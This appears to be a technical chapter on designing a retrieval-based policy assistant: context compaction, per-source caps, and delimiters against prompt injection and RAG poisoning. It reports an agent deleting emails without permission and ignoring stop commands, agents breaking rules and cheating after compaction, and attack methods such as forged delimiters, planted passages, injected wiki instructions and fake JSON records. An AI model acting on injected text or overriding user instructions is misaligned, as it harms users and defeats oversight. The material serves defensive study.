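### Compaction and the mailbox incident

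In a long conversation, the earlier messages eventually fill the context window. Compaction replaces them with a shorter summary, usually written by the same model. Like truncation, it loses information, but a model decides what to leave out and rewrites the rest. Agent software usually triggers compaction when the context window is about 90 to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026).

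In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, connected an agent to her email inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It began clearing the inbox anyway and kept going after she told it to stop.

The programmer Simon Willison reproduced Yue's explanation on his blog. She said the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the resulting summary left out her original instruction.

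Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted a large part of the inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. The explanation also comes from Yue herself. She told other users that she had earlier removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files and might have missed something. Losing an early instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored later commands to stop.

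Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction alone could cause this behaviour. They gave an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar instruction not to act without permission. Once the conversation exceeded 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted at least one afterwards in 30. These were 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). So compaction can produce the failure Yue described, though this doesn't prove that it did in her case.

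Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining failures may come from other changes in the summary. In one session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails.

### How often summaries lose instructions

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on tasks with a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke the rule while it was in the context. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of trials. Chen then separated the effect of losing the rule from the effect of a long conversation. One model, GLM-5.1, always obeyed the rule in a full conversation of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of trials when Chen removed the rule from a summary, and in none when Chen put it back.

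Where the rule was stored also mattered. In a test with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in a memory entry, and 33 when it was in a tool output. A company's permanent rules should therefore go in a message that the application never summarises.

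Chen deliberately used short summaries. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. A developer who shortens summaries to save money may lose more rules.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues added 15 instructions to long conversations and found that the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. But Salle and colleagues found that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of 269 user instructions.

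The difference probably comes from the tests. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues inserted each instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of existing text, and some of the conversations were many shorter ones joined together. A summariser could easily treat such an instruction as irrelevant. The instructions in the coding sessions were part of the work, and more than a third described features the user wanted. Wang and colleagues also tested instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks, but no method kept more than 28.6% of those, so the choice of summariser probably matters too.

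The 81% average also hides a large difference between kinds of instruction. Summaries dropped 6.2% of requests for features, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Yue's instruction to wait for permission is of a kind that summaries often lose.

Repeated compaction makes the problem worse, because each new summary draws on the last one. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Models differed widely, from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, so part of the rise may reflect which models were still running after many compactions.

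Ordinary performance tests can miss these losses. In the same study, task scores for the two models with million-token windows barely depended on when compaction began, because the agents could recover their progress from saved files. They couldn't recover the rules this way, since the rules existed only in the conversation. The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed had started before the first compaction, so they didn't find that losing the rules caused it.

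### Keeping rules and sources through compaction

The three studies measured lost instructions, but a summary can also separate a document's claim from its source. Suppose the policy assistant retrieves the archived memo early in a conversation, as block B3 in a tool message. A later summary might contain the sentence "Staff can carry over ten days" without the memo's title, date or archived status, so the old rule would read like an established fact.

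The claim may also move to a more trusted role. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that an application with its own summariser sends the summary back as one of its own messages. If the developer chooses a user message, the memo's claim appears to come from the employee, while a system message gives it the company's authority. The supplier's advice to contact its help desk could become an instruction to the assistant in the same way. Comparing sentences to recover the source later, as LMLineage does, was already unreliable in long sessions.

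The summary doesn't need to include old retrieved blocks, because the application can retrieve them again. The application can replace each block with a short note containing its ID and title. Salle and colleagues tested a similar method, which removed old tool outputs but kept a record of each tool call. Combined with summaries, this method performed about as well on a research task as summaries alone.

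If a summary has to include a claim from a document, it should also include the block ID so that the application can still look up the source. Anthropic lets developers write their own summary prompt, which can include this requirement. AWS's *Compaction* warns that on Amazon Bedrock such a prompt completely replaces the default one, so it must also ask for everything else the conversation needs.

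The programming test showed that a request to keep the rules isn't enough. Wang and colleagues instead used a small model to copy any lasting instruction from each user message into a separate list, which the application added after every summary. The list captured between 90.3% and 95.1% of the instructions, and the answering model's compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because the test questions offered two answers.

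If a retrieval application using this method puts documents inside user messages, the small model could copy an instruction from the wiki into the list as though the employee had written it. The small model should therefore process the employee's words before the assembler adds any retrieved text.

Chen also kept the rules outside the summary and restored them after every compaction, which brought violations back to zero and used about 47 tokens. The mailbox test did worse, with 13 failures, perhaps because its agent continued from a summary that could misdescribe its task, while Chen's tasks ended in a single clear request. An application should therefore also require approval in code before an agent deletes anything, so that a missing sentence in a summary can't remove the safeguard.

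Some compaction services don't let the application inspect the result. OpenAI, for example, returns an encrypted item, so a developer can't check whether a rule or block ID is missing. The application needs to keep its own copy of the rules and block IDs, and after compaction it should resend the current rules and any documents it still needs.

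## Limiting how much one source can contribute

Packing whole blocks in order of rank doesn't stop one source from filling most of the prompt. A per-source cap prevents this by limiting how many tokens or blocks one source can contribute. The code is short, but the developer has to decide what counts as one source.

### Why one source can fill the prompt

A retriever scores each chunk separately, so a long document has more chances to rank highly than a short one. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) counted the documents behind the top ten retrieved chunks. On average, the chunks came from eight or nine documents in collections of short documents, but from four or five in collections of long ones.

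Chunks that share text also tend to rank close together. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) notes that overlap between neighbouring chunks leads the retriever to return several similar chunks for one question.

An author can also write text to match the questions people are likely to ask. The motive may be innocent, as with a wiki page of frequently asked questions.

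Repetition can change the answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting tables from government and social media sources. The models normally preferred the government's table. When the social media table appeared twice, with no new source, every model preferred the repeated version, by an average of 30 points on the paper's measure of source preference. The effect was similar, at 34 points, when two social media sources each supplied a table. But the models kept their preference for the government when a single table named both social media sources in its header. This result supports printing a duplicated passage once with both source IDs.

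Paraphrased copies can also influence a model's answer. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) added paraphrases or distinct documents to prompts that already contained one document on each side of a question. With Llama-3.1-70B, paraphrases lost influence faster than distinct documents. With smaller models, paraphrases sometimes had more influence than distinct documents.

### The cap in the packing loop

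The cap is one extra condition in the loop that adds blocks:

```
used = 0
blocks_from = {}                      # blocks so far from each source group
for block in candidates:              # in order of rank
    group = block.record.source_group
    if blocks_from.get(group, 0) >= cap[group]:
        log(block, "over the cap")
    elif used + block.tokens > budget:
        log(block, "over the budget")
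    else:
        prompt.append(block)
        used += block.tokens
        blocks_from[group] = blocks_from.get(group, 0) + 1
```

The policy assistant has 5,918 tokens for retrieved text, and each block takes 600. Suppose the search returns twelve candidates. The seven from the staff wiki (A) rank first, followed by two from the handbook (B), two from the archived memos (C) and one from the supplier's page (D).

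| Source | Candidates | Blocks without a cap | Blocks with a cap of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, staff wiki | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| B, handbook | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C, archived memos | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D, supplier's page | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| Tokens used | | 5,400 | 4,800 |
| Tokens unused | | 518 | 1,118 |

The wiki's share of the blocks falls from 78% to 38%, and the employee now gets the supplier's instructions for entering a request. But the cap also lets in the old memos with their ten-day limit, so the assembler should remove documents that are no longer in force before applying the cap, unless the question is about past rules.

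A cap works only if the search returns more candidates than the prompt has places for. If the search had returned only the top nine, the cap would have left five blocks from the wiki and the handbook, with nothing to fill the other places.

### Blocks, tokens or a share of the budget

A developer can set the cap in blocks, in tokens or as a share of the budget. All three can give the same result in this example, but they differ when the budget shrinks. The longer conversation in the earlier example left 2,918 tokens for retrieval, enough for four blocks.

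| Cap per source | Blocks allowed with 5,918 tokens | Blocks allowed with 2,918 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Three blocks | 3 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| 1,800 tokens | 3 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| One third of the budget | 3 of 9 | 1 of 4 |

A cap set as a share of the budget adjusts when the budget changes, but a small difference in the percentage can change how many blocks fit. At 30%, the cap would be 1,775 tokens, 25 too few for a third block.

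A source limited to 1,800 tokens could still contribute nine wiki tips of 200 tokens each. If repetition sways the model, nine short statements may have more influence than three long ones. Limiting the source to three blocks prevents that, but a block could still be very long if the assembler merges neighbouring chunks. It's safer to set both limits, for example three blocks and a third of the budget.

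None of these caps limits a source's share of the text the model receives. If the search finds only wiki and handbook chunks, a cap of three leaves three wiki blocks out of five, or 60%. To limit that share, the assembler has to calculate it after packing and remove blocks if it is too high.

### Unused space and long documents

There is room for one more block in the 1,118 unused tokens. The next candidate by rank is a fourth wiki block, which would raise the wiki's share to four of nine. Leaving the space empty is a reasonable default. If the developer wants to use it, a second search limited to the handbook would be better than adding the wiki block, because both handbook candidates from the first search are already in the prompt.

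Any rule for limiting sources should be set in advance and recorded in the log. *Structure and Diversity Aware Context Bubble Construction for Enterprise Retrieval Augmented Systems* (2026) describes a system that gives each section of a document a share of the token budget. When a section has no suitable chunks left, its remaining tokens go to a common pool or to other sections, and the system records the chosen policy in its audit log. The same approach would work with shares assigned to sources instead of sections.

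That system also rejects a chunk if too many of its words already appear in the selected text. This removes repetition, but it can't replace a cap. Like grouping near-duplicates, this check could drop the handbook's current rule because the memo's sentence is almost identical.

A cap does the most harm when the best answer comes from one long document. Suppose the employee asks for all the rules on leave, which fill eight chunks of the handbook. A cap of three chunks per source would remove five of them, perhaps including an exception to a rule that stays in.

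The developer can raise or remove the cap for documents that are official and in force, using the trust level and status in the provenance record. All eight handbook blocks, 4,800 tokens in total, would then fit. The application could also lift the cap when the employee names the document she wants. The safety of both exemptions depends on who can edit the document. If the handbook were as open to editing as the wiki, anyone could use the exemption to fill the prompt.

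### What counts as one source

The seven wiki chunks might come from seven different pages. Whether the cap applies to them depends on how the assembler groups chunks.

| Group by | Result with a cap of three | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| File or page | All seven wiki pages count separately, so the cap has no effect | One author can spread text over many pages |
| Web domain | The wiki, handbook and memos share one intranet address, so the wiki takes all three of their places | Unrelated authors share a domain, and one owner can have several |
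| Account or author | Each wiki editor gets a separate cap | One person may have several accounts, and one page may have several editors |
| Party in control | The handbook and memos share a cap, so one memo block drops out | Someone has to keep the record of who controls what |

Grouping by domain gives the worst result here, because the prompt would contain three wiki blocks and the supplier's page but no handbook. Grouping by the party in control works best, because it reflects who can change the text. The wiki should count as one source, since any employee can edit any page.

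A fixed group can still miss that one text copies another. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) groups retrieved records relative to a particular claim before they reach the model. If a wiki page repeats the handbook's rule on carrying over holiday, the two count as one piece of evidence for that rule. The page's tips on filling in the form may still be independent.

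Someone can get around the cap by posting copies under several identities. If each account may contribute three blocks, one person with three accounts can fill all nine places. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) reports that passages from such attacks took an average of 4.00 or 3.75 of the top ten places, depending on the ranking software, when competing with passages from a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages. But the benchmark inserted the attack passages directly into the list of candidates before reranking, so the figures don't account for the difficulty of getting them retrieved.

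How well a cap works depends on how hard it is to get another identity. A company can tie each wiki account to an employee, but on the open web anyone can get a new account or domain cheaply.

### How few planted passages can change an answer

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five texts for each target question in a database of about 2.7 million passages from the Natural Questions dataset. The models, which included GPT-4 and PaLM 2, gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the questions. The result is now two years old.

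The system retrieved five passages for each question, so the planted texts could fill all five places. A cap would have prevented that if it had recognised them as one source. However, the attack still worked when the planted texts were a small minority. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a test from the same work in which the system retrieved 50 passages, at most five of them planted, and the attack succeeded for 41% of the questions.

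Mohanty and colleagues reused the planted texts with a different retriever and different models, and the attack succeeded 79% of the time without a defence. In tests of their own defence, it succeeded on 13% of the questions when one of the five retrieved passages was planted, and on 42% when two were. In the policy assistant, a source that fills its cap of three has a 38% share, which is close to two in five. The collections and defences differ, so the 42% doesn't predict the assistant's error rate, but it does suggest that a 38% share is too much for a source that anyone can edit.

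The share of passages that one source can safely contribute varies between collections, so a developer would have to measure the limit for each one. One part of the defence scored each passage by how well it agreed with the others. Mohanty and colleagues had expected planted passages to score higher only once they made up half of the total, but this happened at 21% for Natural Questions, 25% for HotpotQA and 56% for MS MARCO. They tried to predict these values from the wording that passages have in common, but the prediction failed for MS MARCO.

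Filtering out exact duplicates did not affect the attack, because a language model had written each planted text separately. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a single planted text per question was enough to manipulate the answers on several datasets, and any per-source cap above zero would still admit that text.

### Answering from each passage separately

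Asking several models the same question doesn't protect against planted text if they all read the same passages. Mohanty and colleagues used three models from different companies and found agreement as high as 0.96, because the models had read the same planted text, while the attack succeeded almost every time.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, separated the passages instead. Their method, RobustRAG, has five steps in its keyword version:

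1. Divide the retrieved passages into groups, by default one passage per group.
2. Ask the model to answer from each group alone, or to reply that it doesn't know.
3. Extract the keywords from each answer, counting a keyword only once per answer.
4. Keep the keywords that appear in enough answers.
5. Ask the model for a final answer based on those keywords, without the passages.

A second version combines the model's predictions for each next word across the groups, which requires access to its token probabilities.

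This can guarantee that a planted passage won't change the answer to a multiple-choice question. Suppose one of ten passages is planted and the other nine split six to three. The planted passage adds at most one vote, so it can't change the winner. If the nine split five to four, it can create a tie, and the guarantee no longer applies. For written answers, Xiang and colleagues work out every set of surviving keywords the attacker could produce, then check the answer for each set.

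With one planted passage in ten, they could guarantee a correct answer for 69 to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38% of short-answer questions, whatever the attacker wrote in that passage. In tests with actual attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from as much as 100% to 15% or less. Each question-answering test used 100 questions, and these results come from two seven-billion-parameter models.

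RobustRAG's guarantee requires useful, honest passages to outnumber malicious ones. When half the passages were planted, it covered no questions. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary RAG system. The slowdown stayed below tenfold because each call contained only one passage.

The method can also lose information. One model's score for written biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100 with the keyword version. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require combining passages. In the policy assistant, a rule in one handbook chunk and its exception in another would go to separate calls, so neither call would contain both.

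With one passage per group, a source that has three blocks gets three votes. An assembler could group all the blocks from one source together, but the policy assistant has only four sources. If the wiki repeats the memos' old limit and the supplier's page doesn't answer the question, the old limit wins two to one for ten days, even though nobody has attacked the system.

The keyword filter wouldn't help with so few answers. In the short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in at least 20% of the answers or in three of them, whichever was lower. With three answers, one appearance is enough, so both "five" and "ten" would be kept. At least six groups have to answer before the filter can remove anything.

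### Successors to RobustRAG

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each document. A natural language inference model then checks the answers for contradictions, and the software keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are the same size, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. The answering model then reads the full text of those documents, so it can combine details that keywords would lose.

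The results below are for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, with an injected instruction in one of ten passages.

| Method | Accuracy without an attack | Attack in the first passage | Attack in the tenth passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

The main guarantee assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the contradiction checker makes few errors. An attacker who controlled three wiki blocks out of eight would exceed the one-fifth limit.

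Shen and colleagues treat rank as a sign of reliability because web search engines have decades of defenses against manipulation. Xiang and colleagues don't, because attackers can influence rank. In the policy assistant, rank measures only how well a chunk matches the question, so Xiang and colleagues' caution applies. Another version of ReliabilityRAG samples documents according to numerical weights, which a company could base on the trust levels in its provenance records.

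*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate model calls by comparing the embeddings of combinations of retrieved texts and looking for a combination close to most of the others. More than half of the combinations must be free of planted text. Ten passages taken in pairs give 45 combinations. Two planted passages leave 28 clean pairs, but three leave only 21, which is less than half. The condition can therefore fail even when well under half of the passages are planted.

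Tan and colleagues report 1% attack success and 71% accuracy on MS MARCO when 20% of the retrieved passages are planted. The method defends against false information rather than injected instructions. It averages the embeddings of the chosen texts, so an application that needs citations would have to keep the texts themselves.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to measure how each document changes that model's internal representation of the question. It removes documents that differ from the majority, keeps at most half (rounded up), and calls the answering model only once. Its guarantee assumes that fewer than half of the documents are planted, that the honest ones resemble one another, and that the planted ones look different.

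All of these methods favour agreement, which is a problem when the official source is outnumbered. If the wiki and the memos both give ten days, the software may remove the handbook. For company policy, the software needs a rule that puts the current handbook first, however many other documents disagree with it.

Attackers can also adapt. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a more varied set of planted passages against eight defences, including RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG. These passages matched or outperformed earlier attacks in most configurations. Mohanty and colleagues' defence cut attack success from 79% to 1%, but after the attacker made small changes to avoid the defence's first check, success was 62% with the defence and 56% without it.

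### Short instructions

A cap limits how much text a source contributes, but a short instruction can still fit under it. The wiki's one-sentence instruction for AI assistants to send leave questions to an outside contact takes up a small part of one block, so it would fit under a cap of three blocks or even one.

Xiang and colleagues tested what happens when one of ten retrieved passages contains an injected instruction. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 66 to 97% of short-answer questions with the two models tested, both of which are now old. A cap of one block per source would still have admitted that passage.

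Separate answering limits how much such an instruction can affect the final text, because the instruction reaches only one of the calls. Separate answering can't limit what the model does during that call. If the model can send emails while it reads the wiki block, it may follow the instruction before the software compares any answers. The separate calls should therefore have no access to tools.

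## Marking retrieved text with delimiters

Once the assembler has chosen its blocks, it has to show the model where each one begins and ends. The policy assistant delimits each block with a header in square brackets and a closing line such as `[End of B2]`. The model usually follows these cues, but no software enforces them.

### Why a delimiter is weaker than a query parameter

Databases once had a similar problem. If an application builds a database command by joining its own words to whatever a visitor types into a form, the visitor can type a quotation mark that ends the value early, then add a command. This attack is called SQL injection. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the application sends the command with a placeholder:

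```
SELECT days FROM leave_rules WHERE staff_type = ?
```

The database receives the value separately, so even if the value contains quotation marks or a whole command, the database only looks for a staff type with that name.

A parameterised SQL query uses question marks as placeholders to keep data separate from instructions, but a prompt has no equivalent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token. Marking the data can make an injection harder, but it may never protect as well as a parameterised query does.

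*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compares prompts to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as voices. Callers who learned to imitate the tones made free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Common language models have no such channel, though message roles come closer to one because developers train models to respect them.

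### Fixed tags

The simplest method puts the same marks around every block and explains them in the system prompt. *RAISED* (2026) describes the version in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on simulated email, banking and office tasks. This version wraps every tool response in « and », and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions between those marks.

Fixed tags make it less likely that the model will credit one source with another's words by accident.

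The choice of delimiters can affect how many prompt injections succeed. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) compared 84 pairs and found that long ones with repeated symbols and an explicit word such as "BEGIN" let the fewest injections through. OpenAI's Model Spec describes blocks labelled `untrusted_text`. In *Regarding the “untrusted_text blocks” Described in the Model Spec*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one developer reports that GPT-4.1 was less likely to obey text inside such a block. This is only one anecdote, but a label documented by the model's maker is a sensible first choice to try.

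Fixed tags fail when someone copies them into a document. A wiki editor who knows the format could type a block's closing line into a page, followed by a header naming the handbook and a rule that allows ten days. The prompt would then seem to contain a handbook block that the assembler never created, and the model could cite the handbook for the false rule. Text after a forged closing mark may also seem to be part of the company's instructions. Losing a closing mark when text is cut to fit can have a similar effect without any attacker.

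### Escaping marks inside a chunk

Before the assembler adds its own delimiters, it escapes each chunk by changing any characters that could be mistaken for one. If it replaces square brackets with round ones, a forged closing line in the wiki reaches the model as `(End of B1)`, and only the assembler can write `[End of B1]`.

The code has to escape the marks that the prompt uses. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) examines Handlebars, a widely used template language that escapes inserted text by default. Handlebars follows escaping rules made for web pages, which change angle brackets but not square brackets, colons or the hash signs of Markdown headings, so a forged `[End of B2]` would pass through unchanged.

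Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four models, and most of the trials had an instruction hidden in a document. The results below show how often GPT-4o mini followed that instruction instead of doing its task.

| What the injected text imitated | Without escaping | With escaping |
|---|---|---|
| XML tags, which use angle brackets | 94% | 75% |
| Markdown headings | 88% | 88% |
| Role names followed by a colon | 100% | 100% |
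| Nothing (a plain instruction) | 88% | 90% |

Escaping helped with the XML tags, but three-quarters of those attacks still worked because the model could still read the instruction. The last row has no forged marks for escaping to remove. In the policy assistant, the wiki's instruction for AI assistants to send leave questions to an outside contact belongs in that row, because it sits inside correct marks and contains no suspicious characters. *PARSE* (2026) similarly argues that delimiters in general give the model no signal when malicious text imitates a document's content.

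The choice of model mattered more than escaping. GPT-4.1 mini followed the plain instruction every time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an injection in any condition. Rashidi put the developer's instructions and the document in the same user message, so an application with a separate system message may do better. Each percentage in the table comes from only 16 scenarios, repeated three times.

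*enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing personal AI assistants, includes a working example of escaping. Its code removes invisible characters and characters that reverse text direction, puts a visible label before any line that looks like the start of a new message role, and breaks up the marks that close a code block by inserting an invisible character. This last step has to come after the others because the removal step would delete the inserted character. *enclawed* does not claim to offer a complete defence.

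### A random value for each request

The assembler can also add a random value to the marks and generate a new one for every request:

```
[B1 7f3a9c2e | Staff wiki | Any employee can edit | March 2026 | Holiday tips]
Check your balance before you ask your manager about carrying days over.
[End of B1 7f3a9c2e]
```

The eight characters have 16 possible values each, so there are 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Someone who edits the wiki today can't know which one tomorrow's prompt will use, so they can't write its exact closing mark, even if they have a copy of the system message from an earlier request.

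Choosing delimiters from a prepared list is weaker than generating new ones for each request. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* used such a list, and *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) points out that anyone could read it in the public code. A model may also repeat its delimiters in an answer, where an attacker can copy them for a later request. The newer method therefore generates them afresh each time. The application should still strip the generated value from answers and keep it separate from the block ID, which has to stay the same throughout a conversation for citations to work.

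A random value in the delimiter prevents retrieved text from forging it exactly, but a model doesn't compare strings character by character as a parser would. It may treat a similar closing line as the real one even if the value is wrong or missing. The assembler therefore still needs to escape lookalike delimiters. Neither measure stops the model from reading and possibly following a plain instruction inside the correct delimiters.

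### Length prefixes and JSON fields

A length prefix gives the length of the text that follows. The handbook's sentence on carrying over holiday has 65 characters, so its header could include `length=65`. A program would read exactly 65 characters and treat any closing mark among them as text. A model has no such counter, so the prefix gives little protection in the prompt, though it helps software that reads the logs later.

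JSON puts each chunk in a named field, and a standard encoder escapes any quotation marks inside it. This stops a JSON parser from mistaking the chunk's text for a new field, but a model can still make that mistake. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues tested this on six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They placed text resembling an extra record inside a field that outsiders could write, then asked simple questions such as who had written the first comment. The models gave the forged answer in 31 to 43% of cases, even though the quotation marks were correctly escaped. GPT-5.2 gave the forged answer about as often when the forged text used the wrong punctuation.

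These attacks mislead the model about a source without giving it an instruction. In the policy assistant, a wiki page could contain text that looks like a handbook record, and a defence that checks only for instructions would miss it.

Choi and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to strip quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from outside text. This cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less on JSON, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

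The second remedy added a random six-character suffix to every field name and an instruction to trust only fields that had it. This also reduced the attack success rate to 3% or less. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed for the OpenAI and Google models but fell from 81% to 74% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time even when the forged fields had the correct suffix, which is surprising if the suffix works like a password. The added instruction may explain much of this low rate, because it alerted the model to fake fields. A test on web pages gave each page element a random ID instead. Attacks there never succeeded when the attacker didn't know the ID, but succeeded 60 to 100% of the time when the attacker did. An assembler that uses JSON should therefore add a random value to the field names, keep it secret and explain it in the system message.

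### Spotlighting

A closing mark can be hundreds of tokens away from the text it applies to. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed marking the whole passage instead. Their three methods, collectively called Spotlighting, each include an instruction in the system message not to obey the marked text. The table shows what each method does to the words "Permanent staff" and how often injections succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised documents.

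| Form | What the model receives | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<Permanent staff>>` | About 30% |
| Datamarking | `Permanent^staff` | 3.1% |
| Encoding, here in base64 | `UGVybWFuZW50IHN0YWZm` | 0.0% |

Without a defence, the rate was between 50 and 60%. On a question-answering task, datamarking left it at 8.0% and encoding at 1.8%.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The models were from 2023 or earlier, and the 1,000 test documents were synthetic. Each document contained a variation of one simple attack, an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. The attack counted as a failure if the model mentioned the keyword but also wrote a summary.

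The perfect score for encoding also needs careful interpretation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo performed much worse on ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, and a model that can't read a document properly can't follow instructions hidden in it. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

Hines and colleagues advise against plain delimiting because anyone who learns the marks can copy them. The simplest form of datamarking adds no marks to text without spaces, so they suggest placing a random mark at random points between tokens. If the text is encoded instead, the encoding has to be one that an attacker can't exploit by preparing text in advance, which rules out simple letter substitution.

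### Tests with stronger attacks

Later studies let attackers refine their text by trial and error. Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of Spotlighting that places marks throughout the text in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They ran an automated search for wording in a calendar entry that would make Gemini 2.0 leak a passport number. Spotlighting was only marginally successful, even though the search had run against an undefended model and so hadn't adapted to the marks.

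The difference from the 2024 results probably comes from the attacks, since Hines and colleagues didn't optimise theirs against the model. The models also differ, and Gemini 2.0 is no longer current.

In the same test, a warning placed after the retrieved text worked much better than a similar one placed before it. Shi and colleagues then ran the search again with each defence in place. The adapted attacks did at least as well as the earlier ones in 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence.

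Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report a larger change on AgentDojo. Against Spotlighting, attacks from the benchmark's fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in a public competition also found 265 successful attacks. Repeating the user's request after the retrieved text did no better against the search, so putting a reminder after the text isn't enough to make it safe. Nasr and colleagues describe Spotlighting as delimiters around a text, so their result doesn't show how well datamarking or encoding would resist such attacks.

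*LLMail-Inject* (2025), another public challenge, combined datamarking with delimiters that had a random suffix, and kept the exact marks secret from participants. This secrecy is realistic for an application that generates new marks for each request, but a developer should also test against an attacker who knows the method.

The instruction that accompanies the marks also needs testing, because a warning that works on one model and task may do nothing on another. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) asked models to grade answers that contained text designed to win a high grade. On mathematics problems, a warning in the system message that the answer was untrusted cut the attack's average success from 43% to 2% for GPT-5.4, but only from 57% to 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On a task with scores from 1 to 10, the attack's average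 success against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was higher with the warning (89%) than without it (80%). Results varied widely between runs, so small differences mean little.

### What marking costs

A random value uses few tokens. The nine blocks in the earlier example left 518 tokens unused, so all nine still fit if the value adds no more than 57 tokens to each.

Datamarking uses far more tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a 560-token chunk has about 420 words. If each mark between words adds one token, the block grows from 600 tokens to about 1,020, and only five blocks fit in the budget instead of nine. The handbook may not be among those five. Base64 makes text a third longer in characters, and tokenizers usually split it into shorter pieces than they do ordinary prose.

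Marks inside the text can also make it harder to read. Hines and colleagues found no loss from datamarking on four standard language benchmarks, but those used ordinary prose. In Python code, the spaces at the start of a line are part of the program, and in a plain-text table, spaces separate the columns. If the assembler replaces the spaces in a table of leave allowances by staff grade, the model may match an allowance to the wrong grade.

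Altering the text also complicates citations. If the model quotes `Permanent^staff`, a search for that string in the stored handbook finds nothing. The application has to remove the marks before it compares the quotation with the source. If the passage was encoded, the application has to rely on the model to decode it correctly.

### When delimiters are worth using

Every block should have delimiters, at least so that the model can cite it and tell the sources apart. A fixed format is enough for that purpose, as long as nobody hostile can write to the collection.

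The policy assistant can't rely on that, so its assembler should escape lookalike marks and add a fresh random value. Both take little effort. Datamarking is harder to justify there because it would remove four of the nine blocks and could damage tables of leave allowances. It makes more sense for short passages of prose from unknown authors, such as incoming emails, if tests on the application's own model show a benefit.

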